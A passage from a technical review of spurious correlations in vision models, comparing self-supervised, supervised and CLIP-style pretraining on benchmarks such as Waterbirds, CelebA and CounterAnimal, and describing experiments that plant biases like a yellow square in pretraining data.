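Supervised training did better on every dataset except Waterbirds, often by a wide margin. But average accuracy after SimSiam was 50.7% on Waterbirds and 55.8% on MetaShift, where guessing gives 50%. These networks had barely learned to recognise the animals in any group, so their low WGA isn't specific evidence that they relied on a spurious correlation. The earlier results from scratch-trained networks showed that Waterbirds has too few images for this kind of test. CelebA has enough images, and supervised training led by only four points there.

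Hamidieh and colleagues tried three ways of resampling the groups before self-supervised training, which should help if unequal group sizes caused the problem. Repeating minority images until the groups were equal raised readout WGA by 4.1 points on CelebA and 2.7 on MetaShift, but lowered it by 5.3 on Coloured MNIST and 19.4 on Spurious CIFAR-10. Discarding majority images, or matching the group sizes in the validation data, also helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

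This fits the theory, in which the background dominates even when the groups are equal. It could also reflect a loss of variety, because discarding images leaves fewer to learn from and repeating them adds copies of the same few counterexamples. On Spurious CIFAR-10, repeating images lowered average accuracy from 75.0% to 57.4%, so the features became worse for the task as a whole.

Their own remedy, LateTVG, needs no group labels. It passes one altered copy of an image through the ordinary network and the other through a pruned version, in which the smallest weights in the last few layers are zero. Training then brings the two outputs together:

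$$v_1=f(x_1),\qquad \tilde v_2=\tilde f(x_2)$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary network and $\tilde f$ is the pruned one. Hamidieh and colleagues expect pruning to affect minority images most. These images would then contribute more to the loss, and the network would learn features that survive pruning.

Some of the headline results for readout WGA are inconsistent with the corresponding average accuracies. On MetaShift, WGA rises from 42.3% to 79.6%, but the average accuracy is 70.1%, and the worst group can't do better than the average over all groups. Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds have the same problem, so at least some of the paired figures probably come from different runs. The means in the table above don't have this problem. They show a gain of 18 points on MetaShift, smaller gains on three other datasets, and a loss on Coloured MNIST.

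A further experiment makes it less certain that pruning reduces reliance on the background. Hamidieh and colleagues trained networks on 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues and tested them on images with the object greyed out. The strongest pruning reduced accuracy on these images from 61.6% to 50.7%, but it also reduced accuracy on complete images from 79.5% to 68.4%. These losses are almost equal, so the network seems to have become worse at using the whole image. Milder pruning was more selective, reducing accuracy by 1.5 points on complete images and by 6.0 points on images where copies of the surroundings covered the object.

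### When each result should hold

Much of the disagreement comes from how far the easy feature alone can lower each objective's loss. In MNIST-CIFAR, whether the digit is a 0 or a 1 is enough to predict the label but not to pick out one image among many. SimCLR makes two augmented copies of each image and trains the network to match them. In a batch of 128 images, each copy has 255 candidates, and about 127 of them show the same digit. A network that encoded only the digit's class could not distinguish between those 127, so its loss would be roughly $\log127\approx4.8$. Encoding the vehicle as well can therefore lower SimCLR's loss substantially, whereas the supervised loss is already near zero. Differences in handwriting could also help separate the images, but photographs of cars and planes vary much more.

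Real backgrounds fall between these digits and the random numbers in how precisely they identify an image. Thousands of photographs show water, but a particular shoreline may appear in only one. A network trained contrastively on bird photographs can therefore use the background to identify each photograph almost uniquely, even though the supervised shortcut requires only the broad category. This makes suppression more likely than the MNIST-CIFAR result suggests.

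The image alterations add to this effect. Shi and colleagues altered the digit and the vehicle separately before joining them, so both copies always contained some of the vehicle. Cropping a whole photograph can leave the object out. If each random crop has a 60% chance of including a recognisable part of the bird, both copies include one only 36% of the time, while nearly every pair contains some background. Keeping the object in every crop should narrow the gap, but it requires knowing where the object is.

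Colour augmentation can remove a shortcut based on colour. Shi and colleagues left it out for CdSprites because they wanted a readout for colour. Hamidieh and colleagues left it out throughout, so their results on Coloured MNIST may understate what self-supervised training can do on that dataset. Colour augmentation could also harm a core feature such as hair colour, although SimCLR after ImageNet pretraining still had a readout WGA of 87.2% on CelebA.

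Supervised training is the safer choice when labels are available and the data contain counterexamples. Results on CdSprites and the composite images both suggest that supervised training then retains the harder feature, if there are enough images to learn it. Self-supervision is most promising when counterexamples are missing, the core feature survives the alterations, and the spurious feature takes only a few values. Camelyon17 roughly fits these conditions, since any crop of a slide shows tissue and the slides come from only a few hospitals.

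Autoencoders avoid the contrastive shortcut because they have to reconstruct the whole image, but a linear classifier still may not be able to use the features they learn. They did best on the most biased version of Camelyon17 and worst on every version of WILDS-FMOW. Shi and colleagues suspect that autoencoders use too much of their capacity on fine visual detail.

None of these experiments covers masked autoencoders or joint-embedding prediction, in which a network predicts the features of a hidden region instead of its pixels. Masked reconstruction should put some pressure on a network to encode a partly hidden bird, since the background alone can't determine the missing plumage. Feature prediction might put less pressure on it, because the targets also depend on the network being trained, which could learn to produce features that are easy to predict from the surroundings. Training both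 kinds of model on one dataset with an adjustable correlation, then fitting a readout for each feature on balanced data, would test this directly.

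## Tests of CLIP and other models trained on image captions

After fine-tuning, the two CLIP encoders in Yang and colleagues' grid had the worst Waterbirds scores of the eleven backbones. But engineers often use CLIP without training it on the target data, and most tests of its robustness examine it that way.

### Classifying images with text prompts

CLIP's image and text encoders each produce a list of numbers called an embedding. In zero-shot classification, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the class whose text embedding is closest in direction to the image embedding. If $u$ is the image embedding and $v_c$ the text embedding for class $c$, both scaled to length one, the prediction is

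$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\ u^\top v_c$$

With two classes, the model predicts "waterbird" whenever $u^\top(v_{\text{water}}-v_{\text{land}})>0$. This is a linear classifier, like a balanced readout, but its weights come from the wording of two prompts instead of being fitted to labelled images.

Suppose an image embedding has one number for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and the waterbird prompt's embedding minus the landbird prompt's is (0.4, 0.6). A waterbird on land then scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it is classified as a landbird. Every landbird on water is misclassified too, and WGA is 0%. A readout with weights (1, 0) would make no mistakes on the same embeddings, because the first number identifies the bird perfectly. A pair of prompts whose difference was (0.6, 0.4) would also classify every image correctly.

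A low zero-shot WGA can therefore mean that the image features lack information about the bird, or that the prompts partly match the background. The second is plausible here, since the word "waterbird" contains "water". The 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set can't be the cause, because a zero-shot classifier isn't trained on that set.

### Group gaps and what adapters recover

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks and found gaps of up to 80.7 points between average and worst-group accuracy. That figure comes from CLIP's ResNet-50 on Living-17, where it averaged 86.7% but scored 6.0% on the worst group. (CLIP's ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, had a slightly wider gap of 82.6 points.)

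Living-17 does not test spurious correlations, because its groups are subtypes within each class, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape", and they are about equally common. An ordinary linear probe on the ViT-L/14 embeddings raised WGA from 4.0% to 84.0%, so the embeddings already separated most of the subtypes. The record gap is mainly evidence that a class name can describe some members of the class poorly.

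Waterbirds and CelebA are more relevant to the question. The table gives the worst-group accuracy (WGA), in per cent, of several classifiers that Zhang and Ré applied to frozen CLIP embeddings.

| Classifier | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 | 25.7 | 74.0 | 62.1 |
| Zero-shot, prompts that also name the background or gender | 55.9 | 27.4 | 70.8 | 72.4 |
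| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9 | 65.9 | 11.9 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 | 78.4 | 36.1 | 36.7 |
| DFR with guessed groups, better of two versions | 63.9 | 65.9 | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 84.6 |

On CelebA, a linear probe trained on the biased portraits had lower WGA than the prompts, by 62 points for the ResNet-50 and 34 for the ViT-L/14. Unlike the prompts, the probe had been fitted to data in which blond men are rare. On Waterbirds, a probe trained on biased data also had lower WGA than the prompts for the ResNet-50, but for the ViT-L/14 its WGA was 40 points higher.

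An adapter is a small network that changes the image embedding before the comparison with the prompts. It has two layers:

$$f(u)=W_2^\top\,\max(0,\ W_1^\top u)$$

Ordinary adapter training moves each image's embedding towards that of the prompt for its class. Zhang and Ré's contrastive version also targets images that zero-shot classification gets wrong. This version moves their embeddings towards those of images of the same class that zero-shot classification gets right, and away from those of the most similar images of other classes. It needs group labels only to choose hyperparameters.

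The contrastive adapter reached at least 83.7% in all four columns, with about 1% as many trained weights as a ResNet-50. Because the encoder stayed frozen, its embeddings must have contained enough information about the bird and the hair to support those scores. But the adapter isn't linear, so it might extract information that a linear readout would miss. This difference hardly matters for the ResNet-50 on CelebA, where the linear DFR classifier scored within half a point of the adapter.

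In another experiment on CelebA, Zhang and Ré dropped the contrastive loss but kept the sampling scheme, which shows the adapter more of the images that zero-shot classification gets wrong. WGA for the ResNet-50 still rose from 36.1% to 84.5%, so most of the gain came from changing the balance of the examples, much as it does in DFR. On Waterbirds, the sampling alone didn't help, and most of the gain came from the contrastive loss.

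The DFR row is a poor estimate of a balanced readout. Zhang and Ré had no group labels for training, so they used whether each zero-shot prediction was correct as a stand-in for the groups. A landbird that CLIP misclassifies for a reason other than its background then counts as a minority example. The Waterbirds scores in that row are far below those that linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings have reached with real group labels.

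### Recognising the background but not the bird

Zero-shot classification can also measure the spurious feature, if the prompts describe the background instead of the bird. Setlur, Garg and colleagues did this in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), using CLIP for images and the language model Llama-2 for text. The table gives WGA in per cent.

| Dataset | Prompt for the label | Same, with an instruction to ignore the spurious feature | Prompt for the spurious feature |
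|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 59.4 | 61.4 | 90.6 |
| CelebA | 77.7 | 86.7 | 95.0 |
| CivilComments | 59.3 | 52.8 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI | 76.5 | 78.0 | 92.4 |

(The paper describes its CelebA task as predicting gender, with hair colour as the spurious feature. But it lists the same score for Zhang and Ré's method as they report for hair colour, so the usual task seems more likely.)

In every dataset, the models identified the spurious feature much more reliably than the label. Asking them to ignore the spurious feature led to a nine-point gain on CelebA but a loss of more than six points on CivilComments. CLIP's text encoder was trained to match captions, so there is no reason to expect it to treat "ignore the background" as an instruction.

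Setlur and colleagues then compared models of different sizes, with different amounts of pretraining data. As scale increased, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank for the spurious feature but stayed the same or grew for the label. They conclude that scale doesn't make zero-shot classification robust. However, worst-group accuracy can improve even if the gap stays the same. For example, if average accuracy rises from 88% to 92% and the gap stays at 30 points, worst-group accuracy also rises by four points.

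The features improved with scale, although the zero-shot gaps did not show it. When Setlur and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings with group DRO, both average and worst-group accuracy rose as the encoder and its pretraining data grew.

Their method for improving robustness uses the models' ability to recognise backgrounds. They used CLIP to predict the background of each training image, grouped the images by predicted background and label, and trained a linear classifier with group DRO. WGA was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA, about two or three points below the result with human group labels. The need for group labels is therefore less of an obstacle than it was when Kirichenko and colleagues proposed DFR, at least when the correlation is known and easy to put into words.

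Published zero-shot scores also vary widely for what appears to be the same network. For CLIP's ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré report a WGA of 25.7%, Setlur and colleagues report 59.4%, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.6%. Different prompts are the most likely reason. This 58-point spread is larger than most of the differences between pretraining methods, so we can learn little about the features of CLIP and a trained classifier by comparing CLIP's zero-shot WGA with the classifier's WGA.

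### Why prompts can fail when the features are good

Setlur and colleagues also offer a theory. In their model, an image has a bird cue $x_r$, which equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a background cue $x_c$, which has no noise and usually agrees with the label. Each caption describes either the bird or the background. With two output features and linear encoders, the image features that minimise a simplified contrastive loss are

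$$\phi_1=\cos\theta\,\frac{x_r}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}-\sin\theta\,x_c,\qquad \phi_2=\sin\theta\,\frac{x_r}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}+\cos\theta\,x_c$$

The angle $\theta$ gets smaller as the bird cue gets noisier. The text encoder gives "waterbird" the same embedding as "water background", because the two captions accompany nearly the same images. The prompts for waterbirds and landbirds differ only in their second coordinate, so the zero-shot classifier uses $\phi_2$ alone. When $\theta$ is small, $\phi_2$ mostly follows the background, and the classifier does worse than chance on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. With prompts about the background, it almost always identifies the background correctly.

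Setlur and colleagues describe the two cues as so tightly coupled in the image features that no linear classifier can separate them. In this two-feature solution, however, a linear combination recovers the bird cue exactly:

$$x_r=\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\,\left(\cos\theta\,\phi_1+\sin\theta\,\phi_2\right)$$

A balanced readout could thus use the bird cue as well as the cue's noise allows, even though the zero-shot classifier fails. Real encoders aren't linear and real captions are far more varied, but the model fits the measurements better than the word "coupled" suggests. In the model, the fault also lies largely in the text embeddings, which a readout doesn't use.

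### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

Poor scores on Waterbirds might be partly due to the odd look of its composite images. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang et al., 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset of real photographs from the wildlife website iNaturalist. The dataset covers 45 animal classes from ImageNet-1k and splits the photographs of each into a common set, such as polar bears on snow, and a counter set, such as polar bears on dirt.

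Models consistently do better on the common set. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the others, a drop of 14.5 points in accuracy. Rubinstein and colleagues measured a drop of 15.0 points for the larger ViT-L/14.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the division relied on CLIP's accuracy. Images selected because CLIP does badly on them will exaggerate its weakness, especially compared with networks that weren't used in the selection. A smaller drop on these photographs for a classifier trained on ImageNet labels would therefore be weak evidence that training on labels makes a network better at ignoring backgrounds than training on captions does. A fair comparison would need a split based only on the backgrounds.

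The drop also needn't come from the background. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by using a segmentation model to outline each object, replacing everything else with grey, then cropping the image to the object and enlarging the crop. If the background caused the whole drop, this should have closed the gap between the two sets. For the ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half remained.

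A second test used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input and leaves the background in place. Its gap fell only slightly, from 17.0 points to 15.2. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP can still use the background. On Waterbirds, AlphaCLIP with the outlines reached a WGA of 89.1%, while ordinary CLIP with grey backgrounds reached 96.0%.

The grey-background test suggests that scenery accounts for up to 6.5 of the 15 points. Cropping and enlarging the animal could explain some of those 6.5 points if the animals in the counter photographs tend to be smaller. In both sets of results, the true label was also used to help choose which outlined object to classify, but choosing without it left a similar gap of 8.8 points.

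### Viewpoint, scale and similar species

Agarwal and colleagues studied the same question by examining CLIP's individual errors. They grouped image patches with similar embeddings into clusters, then blocked the encoder from using one cluster at a time. They measured each cluster's importance by how much blocking it reduced the similarity between the image and the predicted class. They counted an error as background-driven if the important clusters lay mainly outside the animal.

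Of the errors, 6.2% on the common photographs and 7.3% on the counter photographs met this test. These must be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because the figure for confusion between similar classes, 60.4%, is higher than the error rate. Multiplying the shares by the error rates gives background-driven errors on 2.0% of the common photographs and 3.4% of the counter photographs. The background would then explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two sets. Most errors were confusions between similar classes, such as calling a jaguar a cheetah.

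This estimate is much lower than Rubinstein and colleagues', probably because the two methods count different things. Suppose a model assigns "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equal probability from the animal alone, and an unusual background leads it to pick the wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar species, because the important region is still the animal. But greying out the background would correct the mistake, so Rubinstein and colleagues would attribute it to the background. The background's true contribution to errors probably lies between the two estimates.

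Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, COVAR, to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings. They then altered the scale, viewpoint, position or orientation of the results, which produced 396,000 images in all. Changing the setting lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average, with almost no effect on some classes and a drop of over 50 points on others. Flaws in the edited images may have caused part of the drop.

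Making the object smaller lowered accuracy the most. For the ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of background-driven errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but hardly changed the share of background-driven errors. A smaller object gives the network less evidence about the animal and more about its surroundings, while an unfamiliar angle makes the animal itself harder to recognise.

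COVAR also allows comparison of encoder sizes and caption collections. DFN-2B and DataComp-1B are collections filtered more heavily for quality. All six encoders below take 224-by-224-pixel images, and all figures are percentages.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Accuracy in varied settings | Background-driven share of errors | Same share, smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 30.1 |
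| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 35.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1 | 15.7 | 29.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 30.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2 | 16.4 | 33.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 32.7 |

Among models trained on LAION-2B, larger encoders were slightly more accurate, but about the same share of their errors was driven by the background. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that data quality matters as much as model size. The table only weakly supports this conclusion. DataComp-1B gave the best accuracy of the four collections and a lower share of background-driven errors than LAION-2B, but the share for OpenAI's data was no higher when the objects were small. The results are also zero-shot, so some of the differences may come from the text encoders.

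### What CLIP's embeddings contain

A more direct approach is to take the embeddings apart. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs had 30,000 directions, with 64 in use for any one image, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. To estimate how much direction $j$ contributes to a prediction, they multiplied its strength $a_j$ by the rate at which the score $y$ changes with it:

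$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

They flagged a direction when it contributed far more to a confident wrong prediction than it normally does for that class. They inspected the flagged directions by hand and found over 220 failures, caused by words with two meanings ("crane"), compound nouns ("Egyptian cat"), writing in the image, or spurious correlations.

They then compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on the same image embeddings. The prompts were more robust to spurious correlations but worse with ambiguous words and with writing. Zhang and Ré found the same pattern on CelebA, where a probe fitted to biased data relied on gender far more than the prompts did. The ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds is an exception, so prompts aren't always more robust.

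A classifier can amplify a spurious feature that is present in an embedding. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. The classifier relied on a direction that encoded a reddish background, treating it as a sign of a harmless lesion. Adding red to the test images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then trained a second classifier after adding random amounts of that direction to the embeddings, and the same change to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points. Both classifiers used the same encoder, so the difference came entirely from the classifiers.

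*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* examines how CLIP combines an object with its background. The paper pastes photographed objects onto scenes and compares the embedding of the composite, $v_{ab}$, with the sum of the embeddings of the object and the scene:

$$S=\cos(v_{ab},\ v_a+v_b)$$

Across 300,000 composites, $S$ averaged 0.82 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model trained to judge whether each image and caption belong together. The average was 0.72 for a supervised ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k, 0.75 for one trained on ImageNet-21k, and 0.66 for DINOv2. The paper concludes that models trained on captions come closest to adding the object and the background together, which keeps the background prominent in the embedding.

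One weakness of the comparison is that the embeddings of unrelated images can also be similar. If every pair of embeddings from a network had a cosine similarity of 0.6, $S$ would be 0.67 even for three unrelated images. The paper notes that CLIP's embeddings of natural images fill only a narrow cone. Without a baseline for each encoder, it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from addition.

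If an image's embedding is the sum of an object part and a scene part, averaging over many scenes should cancel the differences between scenes and leave the object part. The paper's method pastes each object onto many random scenes, averages the embeddings of the resulting images, and trains the encoder to give each of those images that average embedding. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds, in per cent, for CLIP ViT-B/16 and SigLIP 2.

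| Encoder and classifier | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, ordinary linear probe | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Original model, DFR | 91.3 | 92.2 |
| Encoder trained on the same composites with class labels | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Encoder with background removed, ordinary linear probe | 92.1 | 93.2 |

Removing the background raised the ordinary probe's accuracy by 26 to 31 points, but the result was only about one point better than DFR on the original model, within the margin of error. The original model's features apparently already encoded the bird in a form that a suitable linear classifier could use. Removing the background is most useful when the training data have no minority images, because DFR needs them to balance its data. Without them, an ordinary probe on the original CLIP encoder falls to 24.5% accuracy.

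The method makes the encoder worse at recognising scenes, and it can't separate gender from hair in CelebA because both belong to the same person. Its results also depend on the target embeddings. When one arbitrary vector for each class replaced the averaged embeddings, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on synthetic images but only 11.7% on real ones. So training a network to ignore backgrounds doesn't by itself preserve the features it uses to recognise birds.

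### Traces of the camera

Some spurious features are invisible, such as the traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied these traces in *Invisible Shortcuts*. In a collection of captioned images from LAION, for instance, football photographs tend to be taken with longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so a network can lower its training loss a little by encoding signs of the lens.

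To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, the researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned images in which the topic and the camera settings were associated to different degrees (Cramér's V of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166). They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set with CLIP's objective. They then tested how much image retrieval was disrupted when the wrong answers, but not the right one, came from the same kind of camera as the query. Retrieval was disrupted most in the model trained on the set with the strongest association, which was also the worst at recognising ImageNet classes.

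The same problem affects supervised pretraining. Stojnić and colleagues found that JPEG compression settings were associated with class labels, with a Cramér's V of 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Across four architectures, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k encoded these settings more strongly than those pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and the settings interfered more with recognition. Part of the difference in V may be due to chance, because V tends to be higher when each class has fewer images. Even with no real association, an uncorrected V would be about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k.

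Their controlled experiment on ImageNet-1k is stronger evidence. They recompressed the images so that the JPEG settings predicted the class to a chosen degree, and ResNet-50s became more sensitive to these settings as the association grew. A pretraining dataset that improves the readout for birds, as ImageNet-21k often does, can therefore also strengthen features unrelated to the subject of the picture. Changing the colours and blurring the images during training reduced the effect considerably.

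### Balanced readouts of CLIP and supervised features

A fair comparison of caption training and supervised training would require freezing two encoders of the same design and fitting the same balanced readout to both. The available results come close to this standard but don't fully meet it. The table lists worst-group accuracy (WGA), in per cent, for classifiers that use the real groups and for Zhang and Ré's adapter. None of the supervised encoders had trained on the target data.

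| Encoder | Pretraining | Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | DFR | 88.7 | 73.1 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-Large | Supervised, ImageNet-22k | DFR | 94 | – | Izmailov and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | Supervised, ImageNet-22k | DFR | – | 88.3 | Izmailov and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | Contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 90.0 | Zhang and Ré |
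| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | DFR | 91.3 | – | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* |
| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP 2 | DFR | 92.2 | – | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* |
| ViT-L | CLIP | Linear, group DRO | 93.2 | 90.8 | Setlur and colleagues |

No supervised model in the table matches a caption-trained model in both architecture and classifier. The two ResNet-50s are the closest pair, but one uses a linear readout and the other an adapter.

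On Waterbirds, the linear classifiers on caption-trained encoders scored between 91.3% and 93.2%. They did better than the supervised ResNet-50 and slightly worse than the ConvNeXt-Large, though differences in size and design could account for either gap. There is no sign that CLIP encodes much less about birds than the supervised models do, even though ImageNet's labels name many of the species and CLIP's captions often don't.

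The low CLIP scores in Yang and colleagues' grid are poor evidence that caption training itself leaves less information about the bird. Their ViT-B trained on LAION-2B had a readout WGA of 75.5% after fine-tuning, whereas DFR gave 91.3% in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* for an encoder of the same size trained on the same collection. The fine-tuning in the grid may have damaged CLIP's features, which would be consistent with Kumar and colleagues' theory, although the two experiments could differ in other ways.

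Caption-trained encoders seem to do better than supervised ones on CelebA. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 17 points higher than the supervised ResNet-50, and its ViT-L beat the much larger ConvNeXt-XLarge. Captions describe people's appearance, whereas the classes in ImageNet-1k are mostly animals and objects, so an advantage on hair colour would make sense. But the classifiers on CLIP embeddings were trained on the whole CelebA training set, while DFR used only a few hundred held-out portraits for the supervised encoders. A classifier trained on so much more data could detect hair colour even if the encoder represents it more weakly, and the supervised encoders might do considerably better with as many portraits.

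## Experiments that plant a bias in the pretraining data

A fine-tuned network may respond to a spurious cue because the cue predicted the label in the target data, or because the network already responded to it after pretraining. Comparing downloaded models can rarely separate these causes, since the models differ in many other ways. Researchers can separate the two causes by planting a known bias in the pretraining data.

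They pretrain two networks on data that differ only in the bias, fine-tune both on the same target data, and test both on images that contain the cue. If $B$ measures how strongly a fine-tuned network responds to the cue, then

$$\text{inherited bias}=B(\text{biased source})-B(\text{clean source})$$

where the source is the pretrained network. Both networks have the same architecture, training procedure and target images, so none of these can explain the difference. Repeated runs show how much of it could be chance. The drawback is that a cue simple enough to plant may behave differently from one that occurs naturally.

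### A yellow square on photographs of dogs

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) pretrained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-1k, where dogs make up 118 of the 1,000 classes. For some networks, they added a small yellow square to some of the dog images. They left the labels unchanged, so the square became extra evidence that an image showed a dog. They then moved the networks to other tasks, such as recognising aircraft, food or cars, whose training images had no squares.

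To test for the bias, they pasted the square onto test images and recorded the attack success rate (ASR), a measure from research on attackers who plant hidden triggers in networks. For a classifier $C$ and an operation $T$ that adds the square,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr\left[\,C(T(x))\neq y \mid C(x)=y\,\right]$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies when the square is added. The square can also cause errors by covering part of an aircraft, so the ASR is hard to interpret without the clean network's ASR for comparison.

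When Salman and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only a new last layer, the ASR was higher for the biased source across the target datasets. It was also higher after full fine-tuning, but by less. They show these results in charts without stating the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. When they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with other architectures, the bias again transferred through frozen backbones, but every architecture except ResNet-18 seemed more resistant after full fine-tuning, so the main result for full fine-tuning may overstate the problem for other networks.

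Putting the square on more of the dog images made the source network more sensitive to it. But after fine-tuning, sensitivity showed no clear relation to how common the square had been, and the bias transferred even when only a small share of images were marked. Much of the difference in sensitivity may have been in the source's classifier, which fine-tuning discards.

Salman and colleagues then added the square to the target images at random, so that it appeared equally often in every class. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not remove all of it. This is a little surprising, since DFR often corrects a reliance on backgrounds by refitting only that layer. Perhaps the square changes features that the classifier also needs for recognising objects, so that no choice of weights could remove the square's influence without losing useful information.

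### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias in place

Salman and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the bias persists. As in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theory, training leaves the starting weights unchanged in directions that are absent from the target data, so both biases and useful knowledge can survive there.

In logistic regression, one gradient step changes the weight $w_s$ on a cue $s$ by

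$$\Delta w_s=\eta\sum_i (y_i-\hat p_i)\,s_i$$

where $y_i$ is the label (0 or 1), $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of label 1, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the target images do contain the cue, equally often with both labels, the errors it causes push $w_s$ towards zero. But that push weakens as the classifier fits the training images, and if it fits them well for other reasons, training can stop with part of the bias still in place.

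Weight decay could remove some of the remaining bias. Under plain gradient descent with weight decay $\lambda$, a weight that the target data never affect falls to $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ of its starting value after $T$ updates. Salman and colleagues' experiments don't isolate this effect, but their settings allow a rough estimate. In the experiment with people and dogs described below, about 100 updates with a very small weight decay would leave more than 99.9% of such a weight. In the gender and age experiment, about 200 updates with a weight decay 200 times as large would leave around 60%. Both estimates allow for momentum, which makes the shrinkage about ten times as fast. Later layers in a ResNet can compensate for smaller weights, so even the stronger setting might not reduce the bias by 40%.

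### People, gender and tennis balls

Yellow squares are unlike most natural biases, so Salman and colleagues also created biased datasets by choosing which real photographs to include. For the first, they pretrained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs where people appeared with dogs but not with cats. They pretrained a comparison network on photographs without people. They then fine-tuned both networks on photographs of 485 new cats and 485 new dogs, again without people. The network pretrained on the biased photographs remained highly sensitive to people, whether the researchers retrained the last layer or all the weights.

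The second dataset came from CelebA, with age as the target and gender as the cue. The biased source set had 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, and 1,000 each of young men and old women. The clean set had 2,500 of each. After fine-tuning on 10,000 women, half of them old, the network pretrained on the biased set was more likely to call men old. The bias remained even after fine-tuning on 2,500 faces from each of the four groups.

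| Planted cue | Cue in the target data | Bias after training the last layer | Bias after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square with dogs | Absent | Present | Present, but weaker |
| Yellow square with dogs | Equally common in every class | Partly removed | Removed |
| People with dogs | Absent | Present | Present |
| Gender with age | Women only | Present | Present |
| Gender with age | Both genders, equal in each age class | Present | Present |

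Salman and colleagues also tested biases that ImageNet already contains. An ordinary ImageNet network tends to predict "tennis ball" when an image contains a yellow circle, and "chainlink fence" when it contains a wire pattern. The researchers pasted these patterns onto CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuned ImageNet networks then shifted their predictions towards particular classes, while networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread their predictions almost evenly across classes. CIFAR-10 has no tennis ball or fence class, so the bias is unlikely to come from the target data.

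This comparison is weaker than those with a planted bias, because the pretrained network differs from the scratch-trained one in everything it learned from ImageNet. It might respond to a bold wire pattern even if ImageNet had no fence class. A better control would be a network pretrained on ImageNet without the fence and tennis-ball images.

### How much target data it takes to correct a bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They fully fine-tuned ResNet-50s and chose the learning rate and weight decay for each by validation loss. Before fine-tuning, the biased network had learned to classify gender on CelebA, and three control networks had learned to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces.

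They fine-tuned these networks on 1,024 images for each of 11 other facial attributes. They measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men, where a false positive is a person without the attribute whom the network labels as having it. The gender network was more biased than the most biased control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), but not for the other seven.

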